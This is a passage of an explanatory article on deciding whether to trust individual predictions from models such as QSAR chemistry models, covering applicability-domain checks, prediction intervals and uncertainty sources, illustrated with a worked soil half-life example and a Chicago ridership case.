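# Judging whether to trust a model's prediction: applicability domains, prediction intervals and feature attribution

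## What it means to trust a single prediction

A predictive model estimates something not yet measured from things that are easier to measure. A bank can estimate the chance that a borrower will default from income and payment history, and a pesticide maker can estimate how long a new compound will last in soil from its molecular structure. The input values are called features. Developers build the model by collecting cases with known answers, called the training set, and adjusting the model until its outputs come close to those answers. Chemists call a model that predicts a chemical's property or effect from its structure a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model.

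Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a test set, a group of cases with known answers that were not used in training. The residual for each case is the true value minus the predicted value. Developers summarize the results in one figure, such as the typical size of the error or, for a classifier, the share of cases it classifies correctly. That figure describes the model as a whole, but someone acting on a single prediction needs to know how reliable that prediction is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient, who cares more about how reliable a test result is in her own case than about how reliable the test is on average.

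Three tools help in judging whether to trust a single prediction. A domain check compares the input with the training set, a prediction interval gives a range around the predicted value, and feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to the output.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

A model's accuracy on one kind of case can differ greatly from its average accuracy. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on a collection of Chinese social-media posts sorted by topic. One detector classified 88.65% of the posts correctly overall, but its accuracy was 97.37% on military topics and 75.00% on science. Its error rate on science posts was therefore more than double its overall error rate. Two other detectors had nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. Reporting accuracy on the worst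 topic alongside the average helps, but only for groups that someone has labeled, and the accuracy within a topic is still an average over different posts.

A second difficulty is that equally valid models can make different predictions for the same case. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained a thousand image classifiers for their main experiments, using five kinds of medical image and four network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. A statistical test could distinguish only two of the thousand from the best model in their group. Even so, the diagnosis for some patients depended on those random values. The 50 models in a group disagreed on 1.2% of images for one design classifying blood cells and on 50% for another classifying breast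 ultrasounds.

Some of this reflects small test sets. In one ultrasound group, the models' accuracies differed by up to 16% and the test still could not separate them, so they counted as "equally valid" partly because there were too few images to detect a difference. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are correct, since Lockfisch and colleagues found images that the models consistently got wrong.

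Both of these problems arise when new cases resemble the test cases, but new cases often differ from them. The textbook chapter *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* fits a linear model to the daily number of passengers entering a Chicago train station, using data from 2001 to August 2016. On the last two weeks of that period, which were held out of the fitting, the typical error (root mean square error) was about 865 passengers on weekday totals of around 21,000. In the first two weeks of June 2020, during the pandemic, it was about 17,200. For June 1, the model predicted 20,100 passengers, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 24,300, but the station recorded two passengers. The 2020 intervals were about as wide as those of 2016, so they gave no sign of the change.

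Schulam and Saria (2019) conclude in *Can You Trust This Prediction?* that a model with a low average error on held-out data can still make large errors on particular types of input, or fail once the data change.

### The three questions

To decide whether to trust a prediction, a user can ask whether the input is like the training data, how wrong the prediction could be, and what produced it.

The domain check tests whether an input lies within the model's applicability domain, the range of inputs for which its predictions count as reliable. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's *applicability domain* entry defines this range in terms of a space of chemical properties or structures. The check rests on what Schulam and Saria call the density criterion, under which a prediction is reliable if the training set contains similar cases. They pair it with a local fit criterion,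 which also requires the model to have made small errors on those cases. A prediction can meet the first criterion and fail the second, for instance where the data are plentiful but very noisy.

A prediction interval addresses the size of the possible error. It is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. (A confidence interval is different: it usually concerns an average or a coefficient, and it is narrower because single cases scatter around the average.) The share of cases whose true value falls inside the interval is its coverage. Here the trouble with averages returns. Write X for the features of a new case, Y for its true value and C(X) for the interval. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two promises:

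- Marginal coverage: P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 0.9, where the probability runs over all the cases that might come up.
- Conditional coverage: P(Y in C(X) given X = x) ≥ 0.9, where the features stay fixed at the values of the case in hand.

A patient given a 90% prediction interval wants such intervals to contain the true value for 90% of patients like her. An interval method can reach 90% across all patients and still fail badly for patients like her, provided that it does better than 90% for everyone else.

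Applicability domains and prediction intervals help assess whether a prediction is right, while feature attribution describes how the model arrived at it. An attribution can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong, so it helps only indirectly in judging the prediction. For example, a toxicologist who sees that a prediction rests on a feature with no plausible link to the toxic effect has a reason to doubt it.

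One tool cannot replace another. In the Chicago case, the intervals gave no warning, but a distance score computed from the input features put the first days of June 2020 farther from the centre of the training data than over 99% of the training days. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) describes a toy classifier with two correlated features and a test accuracy above 90%. The classifier mislabels one of four new points, and interval methods fail to flag that point as untrustworthy. In chemistry, Hanser and colleagues argue for checking in stages, first the applicability domain and then the uncertainty, according to *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026).

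A user who doesn't trust a prediction enough can abstain, which means withholding it and sending the case to a person or a measurement instead. The drawback is that some cases get no prediction from the model. In a simulated example, *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* withholds every classification whose probability is within 0.15 of 0.5. This removes 9 of the 50 test cases, and accuracy rises from 78% on all 50 to about 80% on the remaining 41.

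### Where the tools came from

The domain check owes its formal standing to chemical regulation. In March 2002 a workshop in Setubal, Portugal, organised by chemical industry associations, proposed six principles for judging QSAR models. An expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried them out in eleven case studies and reworded them, and member countries agreed the result in November 2004. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model put forward for regulatory use should come with:

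1. a defined endpoint, so that it is clear which effect the model predicts and which experiment would measure it;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of how well the model fits its training data, how robust it is and how well it predicts;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The note to the third principle justifies it by explaining that QSAR models are simplifications, so each can generate reliable predictions only for some types of structure, some physical and chemical properties and some mechanisms of action. The note does not prescribe how to define these limits and recommends further work on methods. The OECD's *Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2004) stresses that the principles only identify useful information and leaves the criteria for acceptance to national authorities.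 A considerable number of the experts objected to the fourth principle, which merged two of the six Setubal principles, because they thought it gave too little weight to tests on chemicals not used to develop the model.

Other fields had the same idea or borrowed it. Schulam and Saria cite early examples in machine learning, including Leonard and colleagues, who in 1992 explored scores that reflect the density and local fit criteria. In 1994 Courrieu used the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all, to mark where a neural network could safely interpolate. Patterson, Whelan and Worth (2021) recount in *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology* that laboratory toxicologists later adopted the concept from QSAR modellers.

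Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, and statistics textbooks have long given a formula for the prediction interval of a linear regression, which assumes normally distributed errors. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, drops that assumption. It sets the width of the interval from residuals on a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the developers keep out of training. This guarantees average coverage as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the new and calibration cases would not change their joint probability.

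Today's attribution methods date from the rise of models too complicated to read. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a simple model around one input and uses that model to estimate each feature's share of the prediction. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which divides the output among the features by a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings in game theory.

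### Three sources of error

The remedy for a wrong prediction depends on why it went wrong. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) separate three sources of uncertainty, and Hosni and colleagues use much the same division for QSAR models.

The first source of uncertainty is noise in the data. Cases with identical features can have different true values, so even a perfect model misses most of them by some amount. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric. For example, a compound's soil half-life, the time it takes for half of it to degrade, varies between soils, samples and repeat measurements. In a study of about 5,000 compounds from the agrochemical company Syngenta, Hosni and colleagues classed each compound by the geometric mean of its several measurements and dropped those whose median would have put them in the other class.

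The second source is a lack of data, which causes what is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds for both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while the coin toss would stay uncertain whatever they learned. When a model has few training cases of some kind, more of them can reduce its uncertainty in the same way that the dictionary does.

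The third source is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is used on. The Chicago station in 2020 is a clear example. Some researchers classify shift as a lack of data, but Malinin and Gales treat it separately because it calls for a different action, which is to collect training data from the new distribution.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example of uncertainty that is not noise but that more data of the same sort cannot reduce. Suppose a hidden coin is tossed once, and every label at site 1 equals the result. Labels at site 0 are fresh coin flips unrelated to that toss, and all the training data come from site 0. A million more cases from site 0 would leave the odds for a label at site 1 exactly even, while a single label from site 1 would reveal all the others there. Young therefore distinguishes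 epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from somewhere else would reduce.

These categories are easier to define than to measure. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on artificial data with known noise. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In one region, the noise was close to zero but the curve was hard to learn. The networks all missed the curve there in similar ways, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low, while its estimate of noise came out too high. A user who trusted those estimates would have wrongly concluded that more data could not help.

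### An example: four chemicals in soil

An invented model will serve to compare the tools. It predicts the base-10 logarithm of a chemical's half-life in soil, in days, from two features:

log10(half-life) = 1.5 + 0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2

One unit on this scale is a factor of ten. The training set has 100 chemicals. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and range from -2.5 to 2.5. Their correlation is 0.6, so chemicals with a high x1 tend to have a high x2.

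Under the European Union's classification rules, published on EUR-Lex, a chemical is persistent if its half-life in soil exceeds 120 days, or 2.08 on the log scale, and very persistent if it exceeds 180 days.

| Chemical | x1 | x2 | Predicted log10 half-life | Predicted half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -1 | -1 | 0.9 | 8 days |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.78 | 60 days |
| C | -2 | 2 | 1.1 | 13 days |
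| D | -1 | -1 | 0.9 | 8 days |

The model predicts that all four chemicals fall below the persistence threshold, but their margins differ widely. A's half-life would have to be 15 times the prediction for the chemical to count as persistent, while B's would only have to be twice the prediction. C appears to have a comfortable margin, but it combines a low x1 with a high x2, whereas the two features mostly rise and fall together in the training set.

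D has the same feature values as A, but it also contains a chemical group that neither feature records. This group slows D's breakdown, and D's true value is 2.6, or about 400 days. The residual is 1.7, which means D lasts about 50 times longer than predicted. It is very persistent by the European criterion. The model would give A and D the same prediction whatever its coefficients, because their inputs are identical.

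The error in the prediction for D looks like noise if we consider only the model's features, because two cases have equal features and unequal outcomes. A chemist who can see the structures would call it missing knowledge. Both descriptions are defensible, since, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out, a richer model can find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. More training chemicals described by x1 and x2 alone would not correct the prediction for D. If none of them carried the group, the data would contain no trace of its effect, and if some did, the model would fit the same line with wider scatter around it. Correcting the prediction would require a third feature that records the group, and measured half-lives for some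 chemicals that have it.

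## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

In the soil example, chemical C pairs a low x1 with a high x2. Whether a domain check flags it depends on how the check measures distance from the training data. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone System Disruption* finds no universally accepted method for doing this. Some methods give an "in" or "out" result, and others give a distance, for which someone has to choose a cut-off.

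### Ranges and hulls

The simplest check, known as the bounding box, uses the smallest and largest training values of each feature. An input passes if min_j ≤ x_j ≤ max_j for every feature j. With two features, these limits form a rectangle. The developer stores only two numbers per feature, and a user can do the comparison by hand.

All four soil chemicals pass, including C, because both features range from -2.5 to 2.5 in the training set. The box ignores correlation, so it includes the corners where a low value of one feature meets a high value of the other, even if no training chemical lies there. It is also sensitive to outliers, since a single training chemical with x1 = 10 would extend its upper limit on x1 to 10.

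Principal component analysis (PCA) helps with the correlation by rotating the axes. The new axes are uncorrelated and ordered by how much the training data vary along them. For the soil data, the first axis runs along x1 + x2 and the second along x2 - x1. C lies 4.5 standard deviations from the centre on the second axis, so a box drawn on the new axes excludes it unless some training chemical is equally extreme. The rotated box can still contain empty regions, and the developer has to decide how many components to keep.

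The convex hull fits more tightly. An input x lies inside it if x is a weighted average of training inputs:

x = w1·x_1 + w2·x_2 + … + wn·x_n, with every weight at least 0 and the weights summing to 1.

(Here x_i is the full set of feature values for training case i.) C lies outside the hull unless the training set contains a chemical whose x2 exceeds its x1 by 4 or more. The computation needed to construct the hull grows very large as features are added, but software can avoid constructing it by solving a small optimization problem for each query to check whether suitable weights exist.

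A convex hull can include regions that contain no training data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training points arranged on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. With more features, the hull can also be too strict. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, applied several domain checks to two models of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how strongly a chemical builds up in organisms such as fish. Each model had five features and 378 training compounds. For the first model, the hull excluded 22 of 95 test compounds, although those compounds had been assigned to the test set at random and were no more unusual than the training compounds.

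### Distance from the centre

A different approach is to measure how far the input lies from the average training case. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike. Mahalanobis distance counts in standard deviations and allows for correlation:

D² = (x - m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x - m)

where m holds the training means and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, this becomes

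D² = (x1² - 1.2·x1·x2 + x2²) / 0.64

Points at equal distance form an ellipse stretched along the direction in which the two features rise together.

Leverage is the same distance in the form that regression textbooks use. If X is the table of training features with a column of ones added for the intercept, the leverage of an input x is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, which works out as

h = (1 + D²) / n

for n training cases. The average leverage over the training set is always (p + 1)/n, where p is the number of features. The customary warning level is three times that average, 3(p + 1)/n, which comes to 0.09 for the soil model. The factor of three is a convention.

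| Chemical | x1 | x2 | D² | Leverage | Result at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -1 | -1 | 1.25 | 0.0225 | inside |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.013 | inside |
| C | -2 | 2 | 20 | 0.21 | outside |
| D | -1 | -1 | 1.25 | 0.0225 | inside |

C fails by a wide margin. A chemical with x1 = 2 and x2 = 2 would be the same straight-line distance from the centre, but it would pass because its leverage would be only 0.06. D passes because it has the same feature values as A.

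The range check can catch chemicals that the leverage check misses. A chemical with x1 = 2.6 and x2 = 1.56 has a leverage of 0.078 and passes the leverage check, even though no training chemical has an x1 above 2.5. Some developers therefore run both checks. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* uses both for a model of how PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, act on PPARα, a receptor in human cells.

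Leverage is easy to use, because the developer only has to supply the means and one matrix. But the matrix has no inverse when there are more features than training cases, and the inverse is unstable when two features nearly duplicate each other. The more serious weakness is that leverage assumes the data have a single centre. In the example of points on a circle, the empty middle has D = 0 and so the lowest possible leverage. Sahigara and colleagues also restrict leverage to regression models, though a distance from the centre can be computed for any model with numerical features.

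The score that flagged the Chicago station's inputs in June 2020 was a distance of this kind. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* starts with 20 features, each an earlier passenger count at one station, and reduces them to nine principal components that account for 99% of their variation. It then measures each day's distance from the centre of the training data and ranks it as a percentile of the training distances. Half the training days lie within 3.7 of the centre. August 15, 2016 has a distance of 4.88, at the 67th percentile, and June 1, 2020 has a distance of 9.39, above the 99th.

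The formula for leverage also helps explain why the station's prediction intervals hardly widened. In a linear regression, the interval's width is proportional to √(1 + h). This factor is 1.10 for C and 1.01 for A, so C's interval is only 9% wider, even though its leverage is more than twice the warning level.

### Distance to the nearest training cases

Measuring from the nearest training cases avoids the assumption of a single centre. The score is the mean distance from the query to its k nearest neighbours in the training set:

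d(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest training cases)

The usual way to judge an input's distance to its k nearest training cases is to compare it with the distances from each training case to its own k nearest neighbours in the training set. If the training cases lie on a circle, an input in the middle gets a large distance, as it should. The measure also works when the training set falls into several clusters.

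Hosni and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test with k = 3. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the training cases' scores, then express the query's score as a number of standard deviations above that mean. Suppose the training scores average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new chemical scores 0.60. Then

z = (0.60 - 0.35) / 0.10 = 2.5

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a chemical from the same source as the training set would score this high only about 0.6% of the time. A chemical is considered outside the domain when that probability is 5% or less, so this one is outside. The cut-off corresponds to z = 1.645, or a score of about 0.51.

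Distance scores are often not normally distributed. They cannot fall below zero, and a few isolated cases in the training set can create a long tail of high scores, so a test that assumes normality may flag more or less than 5% of ordinary chemicals. Sahigara and colleagues instead use the 95th percentile of the training scores, which requires no assumption about their distribution.

A single cut-off for the whole training set has a drawback of its own. Where training cases are dense, a query can lie well away from all of them and still pass, and where they are sparse the same cut-off may reject a query that is no more isolated than its neighbours. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a Novel k-Nearest Neighbours Approach*, give each training case its own threshold:

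1. Compute every training case's mean distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Derive a reference distance from these means: the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
3. For each training case, keep only the neighbours within the reference distance. The average distance to them is that case's threshold.
4. Accept a query if it lies within the threshold of at least one training case.

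A training case with no neighbours close enough receives the smallest threshold in the set. In a simulated set of 50 points, 48 formed a cluster and two lay far from it. Both outliers received the minimum threshold, 0.42, so a query must be very close to an outlier to fall within its threshold. The number of training cases whose thresholds a query falls within is also a rough measure of how well the data support the prediction.

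The 2013 paper reports that its results changed little with k, except when k was very small. With k = 1, a single odd training case is enough to make every input near it count as inside the domain, while a very large k makes the edge of the domain less sharp. The paper suggests setting k to the cube root of the number of training cases, which is about 5 for the soil model.

The method needs the training inputs themselves, and it computes the distance from each query to every one of them unless the software builds a search index. Computing time is rarely a problem with a few thousand chemicals. But a company that treats its compounds as trade secrets can share a leverage matrix more readily than the compounds themselves.

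### Density

A kernel density estimate asks how crowded the training data are around the query. It places a small hump, the kernel, on every training case and adds up the humps:

f(x) = (1/n) × (K(x - x_1) + … + K(x - x_n))

The width of the hump is called the bandwidth. Schultz and colleagues use a kernel that falls to exactly zero one bandwidth away from its training case, and convert the density to a dissimilarity score:

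d = 1 - f(x) / (the highest density at any training case)

A score of 0 means the query lies in the most crowded part of the training set, and a score of 1 means no training case is within a bandwidth of it. If the soil chemicals followed a normal distribution and the estimate reproduced it well, d would equal 1 - exp(-D²/2). This formula gives 0.12 for B, 0.46 for A and D, and 0.99995 for C.

Density handles holes, separate clusters and irregular edges, and it accounts for how many training cases lie nearby as well as how close the nearest ones are. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. If it is too narrow, the domain shrinks to small separate regions around the training cases, and if it is too wide, the domain covers the holes too. Because the kernel stops at one bandwidth, a query just beyond the data and one very far away both score 1.

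Estimating density becomes harder as features are added. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a model of how impurity atoms move through metals, using between 25 and 1,000 features. The score for separating reliable from unreliable predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with the larger sets. They advise selecting features first. Computing time for their whole procedure, including choosing the cut-off, grew roughly with the square of the number of training cases.

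The measures give quite different results in practice. The table shows how many test compounds Sahigara and colleagues found outside the domain of their first bioconcentration model. One test set came from the same collection as the training data, and the other came from EPI Suite, a separate software package. The cut-off for the two distance measures was the 95th percentile of the training distances.

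| Measure | Outside, of 95 from the same collection | Outside, of 108 from EPI Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 0 | 2 |
| Bounding box after PCA | 2 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 5 |
| Mean distance to 5 nearest (Euclidean) | 8 | 13 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 31 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 46 |

With a 95th-percentile cut-off, about 5 of the first 95 compounds should fall outside, and the two distance measures excluded close to that number. The density check excluded almost a third, including some compounds that Sahigara and colleagues found quite close to the training data. This may be partly because each training compound's density includes the peak of its own kernel. Its density is therefore higher than that of a new compound in the same place, so a cut-off taken from the training densities is too strict for new compounds. The EPI Suite compounds differed more from the training data,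 and most measures, though not Mahalanobis distance, excluded a larger share of them.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

All the measures so far use the training inputs but not the measured half-lives or the model. A model of toxicity to fish trained on the same 100 chemicals, described by the same two features, would therefore have the same domain as the soil model, even though it predicts a different property.

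Disagreement among the members of an ensemble does depend on the model. The developer trains M versions, for example on different random samples of the training set, and gives all of them the query. If f_m(x) is the prediction of member m and f̄(x) is the average over the members, the disagreement is their standard deviation:

s(x) = √( Σ (f_m(x) - f̄(x))² / (M - 1) )

Members tend to disagree more where the training data constrain their predictions less. Because each member has learned from the measured values, s(x) can be large even in a region with many training examples if the property changes abruptly there, for instance where a small change in structure makes a chemical far more persistent. Measures based only on the inputs cannot detect such changes. Features that the model has learned to ignore hardly affect s(x), but they count fully in a distance.

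For a linear model, the two kinds of measure nearly coincide. If refitted versions of the soil model differ only through noise in the half-lives, their predictions for an input have a standard deviation of about σ√h, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and h is the input's leverage. The disagreement for C is then about three times that for A, since √(0.21/0.0225) ≈ 3.1. An ensemble of linear models would therefore rank the four chemicals as leverage does, but with more computation. Disagreement adds information when the models are flexible.

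Flexible models can also agree on an unreliable prediction. A random forest averages many decision trees, and beyond the edge of the training data each tree returns the value of its outermost branch, so the trees' disagreement stops growing however far out the query lies. Neural networks of the same design can all miss a curve in the same way, as they did in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues. The members receive the same feature values for D as for A, so they disagree by exactly the same amount.

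This approach requires M rounds of training and M predictions per query, except with random forests, which already contain multiple trees. Researchers also disagree about whether the result belongs with domain checks. Thierry Hanser, of the chemical-software charity Lhasa Limited, lists agreement among a forest's trees as a common domain method, but would move it to a later stage for judging whether the evidence supports a clear decision.

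### Choosing the features and the distance

All the input-only measures depend on which features go into them, and irrelevant features can make a check reject inputs the model predicts well or accept inputs it predicts badly. Suppose the soil check includes a third feature that is unrelated to half-life and uncorrelated with the other two. If A lies four standard deviations from the mean on this feature, its D² rises from 1.25 to 17.25 and its leverage rises to 0.18. This exceeds the warning level of 0.12 for three features, so the check rejects A, although the model predicts A's half-life as well as before.

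Suppose the check also includes ten irrelevant features, and C is one standard deviation from the mean on each, which is ordinary. Its D² rises from 20 to 30 and its leverage to 0.31, but the warning level for 12 features is 0.39. C passes despite its unusual combination of values on the original two features, because the added features raise the warning level more than they raise C's leverage.

Distances also become more alike as the number of features grows. For two random cases with p independent, normally distributed features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about √(2/p) times its mean. That is 100% of the mean for two features and 10% for 200. With 200 features, the nearest training case is therefore not much nearer than the rest.

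Distance also depends on the scale of the features. If one feature is a molecular weight in the hundreds and another is a fraction between 0 and 1, Euclidean distance depends almost entirely on the molecular weight. The standard remedy is to rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Schultz and colleagues do this before estimating the density because they use one bandwidth in all directions. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for scale without this step. A developer can also multiply each rescaled feature by its importance in the model, so that the distance reflects something about the model as well as the data.

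The check can use different features from the model's. The Chicago model uses scores derived from the raw passenger counts, while the distance uses the counts themselves, and *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* advises trying both. A check on the model's own features misses whatever those features leave out, which is why it doesn't flag D. A check on the chemical structure might. Hanser's slides include a test for structural features absent from the training set, such as a boronic acid group that appears in the query compound but in no training compound. This test would flag D if none of the 100 training chemicals had D's extra group, but not if a few of them did.

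Chemists usually compare structures using molecular fingerprints, which turn a molecule into a fixed-length row of numbers. In the common binary kind, each position is 1 if the molecule contains a particular fragment and 0 if it does not. Hosni and colleagues use Morgan fingerprints, which identify the fragments around each atom out to two bonds and assign each fragment to one of 1,024 positions.

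Most positions are 0 for any given molecule, so two unrelated molecules agree on hundreds of fragments that neither contains. Tanimoto similarity leaves those shared absences out. If one molecule has a fragments, the other has b, and they share c, then

similarity = c / (a + b - c), and distance = 1 - similarity.

Two molecules with 40 and 50 fragments that share 30 have 60 distinct fragments between them, so their similarity is 30/60 and their distance is 0.5. The distance runs from 0 for identical fingerprints to 1 for molecules with no fragment in common, so the scores of 0.35 and 0.60 in the earlier test could well be Tanimoto distances.

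Different molecules can have the same fingerprint, because most fingerprints record which atoms are bonded to which but not how they are arranged in space. Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory*, note that these fingerprints cannot distinguish molecules that differ only in three-dimensional form, even though that form can affect their properties. They propose a fingerprint computed from the positions of the atoms. Adamczyk and Staniszewski (2026), in *Scikit-fingerprints*, describe a software library with over 30 fingerprints, more than a dozen measures of similarity or distance, and 11 ready-made domain checks. They add that nobody can know in advance which fingerprint suits a task best. Two careful developers can therefore define different domains for the same model and training set.

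### Images, text and pretrained models

For images and text, the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of how similar they are. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value but not the subject, and two sentences can share most of their words yet mean opposite things. Researchers therefore measure distance between the lists of numbers that a neural network's layers produce as it processes each input. The list from a late layer, often called an embedding or latent vector, tends to be similar for inputs that the network treats alike.

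*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets out a nearest-neighbour check of this kind:

1. Pass a reference set of n cases through the network and collect their embeddings.
2. Rescale each embedding to length 1.
3. Find each one's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and sort these distances.
4. Choose the share α of reference cases that the check may wrongly reject, and take the distance at position n(1 - α) as the cut-off. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.05, this is the 950th.
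5. Reject a new input whose distance to its k-th nearest neighbour is above the cut-off.

After the embeddings are rescaled to unit length, the squared distance between two of them is 2 - 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the check compares only their directions.

The other measures can also be applied to embeddings. In *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026) classify scenes in images of the Earth's surface and compare Euclidean, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances between embeddings. They also test whether reducing the embeddings to principal components helps. They report trade-offs between the distances but do not identify a best one, and they describe extending domain checks to deep networks as an open challenge. Schultz and colleagues suggest estimating density in the embedding space but did not try it.

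An embedding distance depends partly on the model. The network has learned which differences matter for its task, so irrelevant variation affects this distance less than it affects a distance between raw inputs.

The network may also have learned to discard the information that makes an input unusual. A network trained to separate forest from farmland needs only the differences between those two, so it may place an image of something else well within the forest images. Chemical D had the same problem, but here the training process chose the features, and no one can see directly what they leave out.

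Distances between embeddings also do not always reflect chemical similarity. *How Molecular Generative Models Organize Molecular Identity* (2026) examines models that propose new molecules. In one, Euclidean distance between neighbourhoods accounted for 33% of the variation in their chemical similarity, and the angle-based measure accounted for 12%. Even the 33% arose largely because that model's coordinates came from physical and chemical properties. Molecules close together were chemically related, but distances between neighbourhoods were a poor guide to similarity. Nearest-neighbour distances should be less affected by this problem than distances to a centre, because they rely on the local arrangement.

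With a large pretrained model, it is unclear which data an input should be compared with. Developers first train these models on huge general collections, which they often do not publish. Even a user who had the data would learn less from it than expected, because almost any query has a close neighbour among billions of items, and being close to an item with no label for the user's task does not show that the model can do the task.

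The practical substitute is the set of cases used to train the model on the task or to measure its errors. *Toward Controllable Catalyst Inverse Design via Large-Scale Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) uses the data from fine-tuning, the second and more specific round of training, and scores a structure by its mean distance to the five nearest embeddings in that set. A hospital that fine-tuned a general image model on 5,000 labelled scans could use those scans in the same way. If the model was not fine-tuned, the user can instead use the labelled cases on which they tested it.

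The meaning of the distance depends on the reference data. An input far from the 5,000 scans is unlike the cases behind the hospital's accuracy figure, but the model may still handle it well because of something in its pretraining. The check then raises a false alarm, although the hospital has no measured error rate for such inputs that would justify ignoring it. Some commercial models also don't expose their internal representations, so users have to take embeddings from a different network. The distance then depends on how that network represents similarity and, like leverage or a bounding box, uses no information from inside the model that makes the prediction.

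## Setting the cut-off and testing whether the domain check works

Using a distance as a domain check requires a cut-off above which an input counts as outside the domain. The percentile rule and the z-test described earlier set this cut-off from the training cases' scores. Both are designed to reject about 5% of inputs from the same source as the training set, regardless of how large the model's errors on them are. The 5% is a convention, like the factor of three in the leverage rule. A developer needs cases with known answers to test whether the model does worse on the inputs a rule rejects.

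### Cut-offs based on observed error

Known answers also allow the developer to choose the cut-off by its results. Schultz and colleagues do this for their density score, which rises from 0 to 1 as the training cases become sparser:

1. Hold out some cases, train the model on the rest, and record the residual and the dissimilarity score of each held-out case.
2. Decide how large an error is tolerable, and label each held-out case reliable or unreliable.
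3. For each possible cut-off, calculate the precision (the share of accepted cases that are reliable) and the recall (the share of reliable cases that the check accepts).
4. Choose the cut-off with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Alternatively, set a minimum precision and choose the cut-off that accepts the most reliable cases.

The tolerable error in step 2 has a large effect on the outcome. Schultz and colleagues normally call a prediction reliable if its error is smaller than the typical error of a model that always predicts the average, which is a low bar. They also tried stricter limits with a random forest on artificial data:

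| Tolerated error, as a multiple of the usual limit | Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The check still works at a quarter of the usual limit, though it becomes stricter. Nearly every prediction counts as unreliable at a hundredth of the limit, wherever it lies, and the score can no longer identify the few reliable ones.

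Requiring high precision can also exclude many materials that are inside the domain. For their data on how impurity atoms move through metals, Schultz and colleagues used chemical judgement to label materials as inside or outside the domain. With a cut-off of 0.45, 95% of the accepted materials were inside the domain, but only 20% of all the materials inside it were accepted. The cut-off with the best F1 score accepted 80% of them, at a precision of 64%.

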